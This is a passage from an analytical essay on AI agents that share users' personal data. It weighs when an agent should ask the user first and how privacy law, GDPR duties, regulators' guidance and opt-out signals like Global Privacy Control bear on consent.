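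- If every message divided people in the same proportions, about 88% would be in the majority (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). The agent would go against 12% of individual judgements.
- If people split evenly on some messages and agreed completely on the rest, about 43% of messages would be evenly split. The agent would go against half of the judgements on those, or 22% overall.

In the first case, every message would have a minority who disagreed, so no group of doubtful messages would stand out. In the second, an agent that could recognise the contested messages could ask about only those. The real pattern is presumably somewhere between the two.

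Some of this disagreement may be about the facts of a scenario rather than about norms. Annotators did not see the agent's full history, so they may have guessed differently about what was missing, and some may have overlooked a detail. In a smaller exercise for the Camber study, its six authors disagreed less, and sometimes not at all, once a scenario included the missing fact. Tamber and colleagues also selected scenarios in which models leaked, so people may agree more about everyday disclosures.

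### Whose norms the agent applies

Most of these tests take their norms from language models, developers or privacy laws, and a few take them from paid annotators. *Capable but Careless* warns that its labels may not suit every culture, organisation or user. Agents can also pick up norms from their surroundings. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that they become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose information.

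A norm that suits most people can still fail others. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule obstructs a customer who wants to use a specialist travel service, and it does not protect someone who never wants the agent to send those details.

Average accuracy hides this problem. Suppose one seller in 200 is hiding from a violent former partner and must not give out their home address. An agent that always gives the address to buyers who have agreed to collect an item would be right for 99.5% of sellers, but it would also disclose the address of the seller with the most to lose. It would not ask that seller first, because nothing about the sale would look doubtful.

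A standing rule works better here than a prompt. The seller could tell the agent once never to give out the address, and the agent should follow that instruction whatever most people do.

Researchers have not settled how to choose or update the norms. According to Staab and colleagues, *Open and emergent problems in agentic privacy and security*, a 2026 Google Research report co-written by Nissenbaum, argues that agents should uphold contextual norms by design and outlines the remaining problems. Jenkins and colleagues add that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance, because one instruction can set off actions in several settings at once. They say it is contested whether contextual integrity needs to be revised, supplemented or replaced for agents.

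### When the agent should still ask

Models differ greatly in what they treat as doubtful. With nearly the same PrivacyFlow instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user on 3.1% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.3% and GPT-5.4 on 89.4%. Someone with five tasks a day would hear from Gemini 3.8 Flash about once a week and from GPT-5.4 four or five times a day.

The share of sequences in which GPT-5.4 leaked nothing and produced an adequate result rose from 69.9% to 98.2% when approved consultations were counted as successes. But the "user" was another language model that accepted most proposals, and the scoring treated every approved disclosure as respecting privacy, so a careless approval would have counted as a success.

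A better rule compares the expected cost of sharing, withholding and asking. It can reuse *p* (the chance of an objection), *q* (the chance of catching an unwanted disclosure), *L* (its harm) and *c* (the cost of interrupting) from the earlier calculation for prompts. Let *B* be the loss from withholding something the user wanted to share. The expected costs are:

- Sharing: *p* × *L*
- Withholding: (1 − *p*) × *B*
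- Asking: *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*

The table shows three invented cases. All three assume that an interruption costs 5.6 cents and that the user catches 60% of unwanted disclosures, about the rate in Yan's experiment.

| Disclosure | *p* | *L* | *B* | Share | Withhold | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address to a courier | 0.1% | $20 | $10 | $0.02 | $9.99 | $0.06 |
| Address to a marketplace buyer | 10% | $50 | $5 | $5.00 | $4.50 | $2.06 |
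| Diagnosis to a marketplace buyer | 95% | $500 | $5 | $475.00 | $0.25 | $190.06 |

Asking the user is the best option only for the buyer who wants the address. For the courier, asking wastes the user's time. For the diagnosis, asking is far worse than withholding, because a user who approves by reflex would allow a disclosure that almost nobody wants. Per-item consent adds risk in a case like this, though it is usually presented as the cautious choice.

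Four features of a disclosure should make the agent more inclined to ask:

- **Disagreement.** If nearly everyone would give the same answer, the agent can act on it. If people differ, the norm cannot settle what this user wants.
- **Harm.** A serious possible harm justifies an interruption even when an objection is fairly unlikely.
- **Irreversibility.** Telling the user afterwards may be enough for data they can replace, such as a card number, but not for a home address or a diagnosis.
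- **Rarity.** An unusual recipient or purpose gives the agent less experience to go on, and people pay more attention to questions they seldom see.

The agent should first look for a less revealing way to do the task, as PrivacyFlow does. If there is none, it should ask the user when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and either people would disagree about sharing the information or only the user knows a decisive fact. It should settle minor doubts itself and record what it sent. The user's approval is not enough if the information mainly concerns another person. PrivacyFlow blocks high-risk disclosures of this kind, however useful they would be.

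Under this rule, Muse should have asked Robb. Sellers differ about late pickups, a stranger at the door can be frightening, and Muse could not take the address back. Robb also knew that he was out, which Muse could not have learned from any general norm.

Since models disagree so much about what is doubtful, developers should probably not leave the decision to ask the user entirely to the model. Fixed code could make the agent ask whenever it is about to send a home address or identity document to a new recipient, much as AirGapAgent passes on requests for data outside the selected set. Such rules would be crude, and they would miss a health condition that a hotel could infer from a request for a fridge. The user would still depend on the model to notice disclosures like that.

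## Legal duties and limits that do not depend on a click

Code that forces an agent to ask still leaves the outcome to the user's answer. Privacy law often does the same, since valid consent lets a company do things with personal data that would otherwise be illegal. Levinson and Pozen (2026) find in *Disconsents* that US law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about it have grown. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning the approach "in droves". Many of them favour duties that bind a company whatever its users click.

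### The case against relying on consent

Solove calls the usual approach privacy self-management because the law gives people choices and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that consent is often not meaningful and that privacy costs are better judged cumulatively than one decision at a time. Disclosures of Dana's address, calendar and pharmacy order, for example, are better judged together. In an extract quoted in *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (Schneier, 2013), Solove adds that self-management is meant to be neutral about whether a use of data is good or bad, and depends only on whether the person agreed.

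In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) takes a harsher view than in his earlier work, arguing that most privacy consent is a fiction and that stricter rules for obtaining it can backfire. He reasons that people who must opt in to everything stop reading, while companies collect a documented "yes" that may embolden them to do more with the data. The evidence on habituation supports the claim that people stop reading, but the effect on companies is a prediction. Testing it would require comparing what companies do with data they collected under stricter and looser consent rules.

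Richards and Hartzog (2019) take a less sweeping view in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*. They think consent works best when people are asked infrequently, can easily imagine the harm, and have good reason to take the choice seriously. Among the defects they name are unwitting and coerced consent. Robb's "always allow" looks unwitting, since he did not realise what it covered. If Muse had asked him that evening whether it could send his address to a stranger, his consent would have come much closer to their ideal, provided that Muse did not ask such questions all day.

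Solove also describes an American video privacy law that required a person's consent each time a company disclosed what they had watched. Netflix wanted customers to be able to share their viewing on social media more easily, and after it lobbied Congress, the law let one consent cover every video for two years. The law professor William McGeveran objected that people who decide about each video think about the consequences, whereas people who give blanket consent may forget the videos they would rather hide. "Always allow" involves the same trade-off, though Congress at least set a time limit.

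### People differ

The best argument for keeping consent, which Solove accepts, is that people want different things. Some gladly trade their data for discounts or want an app to track their location, and a law that settled every case in advance would override their preferences.

Asking respects these differences only if people answer accurately enough. Suppose a share *d* of people object to a disclosure. A rule that always allows it is wrong for all of them, and a rule that always forbids it is wrong for everyone else. If the law requires a prompt instead, the mistakes come from objectors who approve and from other people who refuse. In Yan's experiment, participants missed 40.4% of unrequested actions and blocked about 6% of the actions they needed. With those rates, asking makes fewer mistakes than always allowing when:

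0.404 × *d* + 0.06 × (1 − *d*) < *d*

This holds when *d* is above about 9%. The same comparison with a ban gives an upper limit. The second row of the table uses the refusal rate from Anthropic's planted command and keeps Yan's 6%.

| Objectors who refuse when asked | Asking makes the fewest mistakes if |
| --- | --- |
| 59.6% (Yan) | 9% to 70% of people object |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 31% to 52% of people object |

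The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad and leaves out the user's time. Neither experiment measured objections to ordinary disclosures. Still, the calculation suggests that the argument from difference is strong for contested disclosures and careful users, and much weaker for people who approve by reflex. A law can also set a default and allow exceptions for people such as the seller who is hiding from a former partner.

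### Who gains power when nobody asks

Defenders of consent also worry that if the user doesn't decide, a company or the state will. Solove shares the concern about the state because a government that replaced consent altogether would have to micromanage nearly every use of data.

The concern about companies is at least as realistic. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced an agreed position on changes to data protection law (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that one provision allows companies to process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI systems, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Under the GDPR, a company relying on this basis must weigh its interest against the person's, but it does the first weighing itself. Companies often rely on this basis for AI training already,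 although the legality of doing so has been disputed. If lawmakers remove the request for consent and put nothing in its place, companies gain power.

Asking users for consent doesn't necessarily leave that power with them. Corren (2023) argues in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* that consent shifts burdens from firms to individuals, who must gather information, decide, and then bear the liability if the decision goes badly. Meta's first reply to Robb's complaint fits this description, since Meta stressed that Muse had followed users' instructions in similar cases. Elettra Bietti also argues in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) that consent burdens people with decisions they cannot meaningfully make and creates resistance to alternatives. Asking therefore protects the user's power only if the company still answers for its own mistakes and some things stay forbidden even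 when the user says yes.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would rather make consent real by requiring whoever designs a consent request to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms. Companies already test comprehension in online ethics training, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer report that their preliminary experiments suggest such tests could also work for consent.

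Testing people's understanding before every disclosure would be too burdensome, but it makes much more sense for a setting that will govern many later disclosures. When Robb chose "always allow", Meta could have asked him whether Muse would check with him before giving a buyer his address. He would presumably have said yes, revealing his mistake weeks before the sale.

### Solove's four duties

Solove proposes keeping consent but weakening it. "Murky consent" would be a limited licence to use data, which regulators could declare invalid if the company breached any of four duties. The table applies these duties to the keyboard sale.

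| Duty | What it would require | In the keyboard sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtain consent appropriately | Stronger methods for greater risks, and no trickery | One "always allow" at setup seems weak for giving strangers a home address |
| Avoid thwarting reasonable expectations | Consent does not cover uses that people would not reasonably expect | Meta had promised checks before sensitive actions, so Robb has a good argument |
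| Loyalty | The company puts the user's interests before its own | Nothing suggests that Meta gained from the disclosure at Robb's expense |
| Avoid unreasonable risk | Consent is invalid if the risk of harm is unreasonable | Sellers often give out their addresses, but usually for an agreed pickup |

The duty of loyalty comes from the law on fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in the interests of people who depend on them. Solove refers readers to Richards and Hartzog's 2021 article *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* for a fuller theory. The idea suits AI agents because people give them far more access than they give an ordinary website. A loyal developer could not word consent prompts to get more approvals for its own benefit, or have the agent disclose a customer's budget to a shop that pays for the information.

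But loyalty gives little guidance when two of the user's interests conflict. Robb wanted to sell his keyboard and also to control who came to his door. Even a perfectly loyal agent could have misjudged which mattered more that evening, so the duty to respect reasonable expectations would probably help him more. Expectations follow practice, though, so if agents routinely give out addresses for a few years, a company could argue that everybody now expects it.

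### Can an agent consent for its user?

These arguments all concern consent given by a person. When an agent clicks "accept" on a website's banner, it is unclear whether that counts as consent, because the GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes and does not specify whether software can give it.

Whether an agent's click counts as the user's consent probably depends largely on what the user decided beforehand. Someone might tell an agent to accept audience measurement by one named newspaper and refuse everything else. When the agent clicks accordingly, it passes on that specific decision. If the user only said "find me a hotel", the click reflects no decision about cookies. In the experiment by Saito and colleagues, agents with no instruction about cookies usually accepted them, but those clicks are hard to describe as informed consent by the user.

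The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered a similar case in its 2020 guidelines, which discuss consent through browser settings. Under the usual conditions for consent, which should also apply to these settings, users should agree to each purpose separately and be told which companies are responsible. An instruction to an agent would presumably have to meet the same conditions, but users often can't name the companies in advance because finding a suitable shop or hotel is part of the agent's job.

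Refusing is much easier to delegate than consenting. A refusal doesn't have to be specific or informed, so a user can tell an agent to "reject everything you can", even on sites the user has never heard of. Solove makes a similar point about automation in general. An agent could therefore handle most refusals, but the user would still have to approve anything important.

The website has a problem too, because the GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. A log shows that something clicked the button, but not whether a person decided to consent. Agents could attach a record of the user's instruction, though this would give the website more information about the user.

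### Who answers for the disclosure

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. Its main chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, states that agents are not legal entities and that the organisations that use them remain responsible for how they handle personal information. The report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy notes in *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

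It is harder to say which organisation is responsible. The GDPR and its British version place the main duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. A consumer's agent may involve the company that offers it, another company that supplies the model, and the makers of several tools. The ICO lists how responsibility is divided among them as one of the new risks of agentic AI.

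The user is usually not the one held legally responsible. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, which would probably cover a private keyboard sale, but it does not exempt the companies that provide the means for doing so. If Robb had lived in Dublin, Meta would have been responsible for its own handling of his address, while the buyer would probably have been exempt for using it only to find the building. A shop that received the address would be responsible for what it did with it.

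The ICO also writes that members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to maintain the necessary controls on an agent without help, so suppliers must make sure their systems are suitable for their customers. On this view, Meta would have to show that the setting was reasonable for an ordinary seller, not just that Robb had chosen it.

### Need and purpose

Two principles in data protection law apply whether or not the user has consented. Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose. Purpose limitation requires it to have a clear purpose from the start and bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible one.

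Minimisation would correct some of the mistakes people make with prompts. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants usually shared a workspace name that wasn't needed, and a company that followed the rule would never have asked for it. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later, which is a problem for products that connect to a whole inbox on the first day. Some of the people it consulted wanted users to choose at the start what an agent may access for each purpose, or to widen access gradually as the agent proves reliable. Others argued that an agent with more context learns faster and gives better results.

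Under the principle, the buyer would still have learned Robb's address, because a buyer who collects a keyboard needs to know where it is. But the principle could have delayed that disclosure until the two had agreed on a time, since a neighbourhood would have been enough before then.

How much data minimisation restricts also depends on how broadly the company defines its purpose. Robb's calendar is mostly irrelevant if the purpose is "to sell this keyboard", but nearly everything about him might be useful if it is "to act as a personal assistant". The ICO warns that organisations could set purposes broadly enough to cover every potential operation, and minimisation would then restrict very little. For agents, the purpose should therefore be the task the user has given, with a new purpose for each new task. I think this would limit disclosure more than any redesign of the prompt, although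 somebody would have to decide where one task ends.

The law is stricter about health, religion and other special categories of data. A company may sometimes rely on explicit consent to use them, but the ICO expects this to be difficult for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service also works without the data. Agents can also infer such facts from ordinary information, as when a hotel booking suggests that the guest has diabetes. The ICO says organisations should assess whether their system might make such inferences and, if it might, have a valid legal basis and tell people.

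### What regulators have done so far

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, published guidance on agentic AI in February 2026, according to Badin's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the regulator advised users in October to set clear limits, avoid giving agents permanent authorisations, and review an agent's memory and history. This advice is sensible and might have helped Robb, but it again relies on users to find the settings and keep checking them.

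Ireland's Data Protection Commission reported on December 4, 2026, that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*). The Commission told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

This protects people whom no consent prompt could reach. The Commission points out that someone who writes to an agent's user probably doesn't know the agent exists, so the user's click could not have counted as the writer's consent. However, the commitments cover only training, so they would not stop an agent from quoting a friend's message to a shop. According to the statement, people can also opt out of other AI training, which leaves individuals to do part of the work themselves.

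Other rules apply once an agent makes important decisions about people. Min's *The ADM moment* describes two that are about to take effect. From December 10, Australian organisations must disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. From January 1, 2027, California will require businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions to give notice beforehand, explain the outcome, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal. An agent that screens tenants could well fall under such rules. Giving an address to a buyer probably would not, even though the consequences can be serious.

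### Signals that people set once

The law can also enforce a choice that someone makes once for every website. P3P, a format for comparing a site's privacy policy with a user's preferences, and Do Not Track, a browser setting, were earlier attempts to offer such a choice, but both "fizzled into irrelevance", in Solove's words. Nothing effectively forced websites to obey Do Not Track.

In California, businesses covered by the state's privacy act must treat a Global Privacy Control signal as a valid request not to sell or share the person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations that it had, among other things, ignored these signals. Compliance is still poor, since Aziz and Wilson found that fewer than half of the sites they could check recorded the opt-out.

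So far, relatively few people have probably found the browser setting that sends an opt-out signal. Firefox and Brave include it, but Chrome and Safari had no built-in version in October 2025, when California passed a law requiring browser makers to offer one from January 1, 2027. Browser makers do not have to enable it by default, so many users may never turn it on.

Europe is further behind. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules, in November 2025, partly to save businesses money. The Commission wanted larger browser makers to let people set their choices in software, and websites to respect those choices. Cornelißen reports that the Council's position places no obligation on browsers. If the most popular browsers cannot send people's choices to websites, the right to send them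 is much less useful.

The Council would also reduce the number of banners by making websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Some cookies that measure advertising or limit how often a person sees an advert would no longer need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Commission had proposed a six-month wait. Someone who regularly visits 100 websites and refuses every time could still receive about 300 requests a year under the Council's version, compared with 200 under the Commission's.

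None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and would then negotiate with the Council. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

### What a signal for agents would need

An agent can already obey part of such a signal on its own, because it sends the data itself and can withhold it, whereas a website's trackers collect data unless something stops them. A signal matters more for what happens after a disclosure. An agent could attach one to an address, telling the shop to use the address only for this delivery, delete it afterwards and not pass it on.

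Global Privacy Control cannot express this, because it consists of a single "no". A version for agents would need answers to at least these questions:

- Which companies must obey it? California's rule covers certain businesses, but an agent also deals with tool makers, other agents and private individuals.
- Does it reach every place where the agent works? An agent in a remote browser would send the user's signal only if its developer copied the setting across.
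- What happens when the user makes an exception? Allowing one shop to keep an address should not cancel the instruction for all the others.
- When does the recipient's permission end, and how would anyone find out that the recipient had ignored the limit?

More detail would make the signal more useful but also more revealing. A yes-or-no answer for each of 8 data items under each of 4 purposes would mean 32 answers and about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible combinations. Most people would probably keep the default, but anyone with an unusual combination would be easy to recognise from one website to the next. A short list of standard terms, such as "this task only" and "no onward sharing", would be safer.

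The law could also make those terms the default for anything an agent sends, so that a recipient would need a separate reason to do more than they allow. The user would have nothing to set or click, and a shop that received an address for a delivery would have to follow the terms. They would have made no difference in the case of the keyboard buyer, who needed the address only once and was already on his way.
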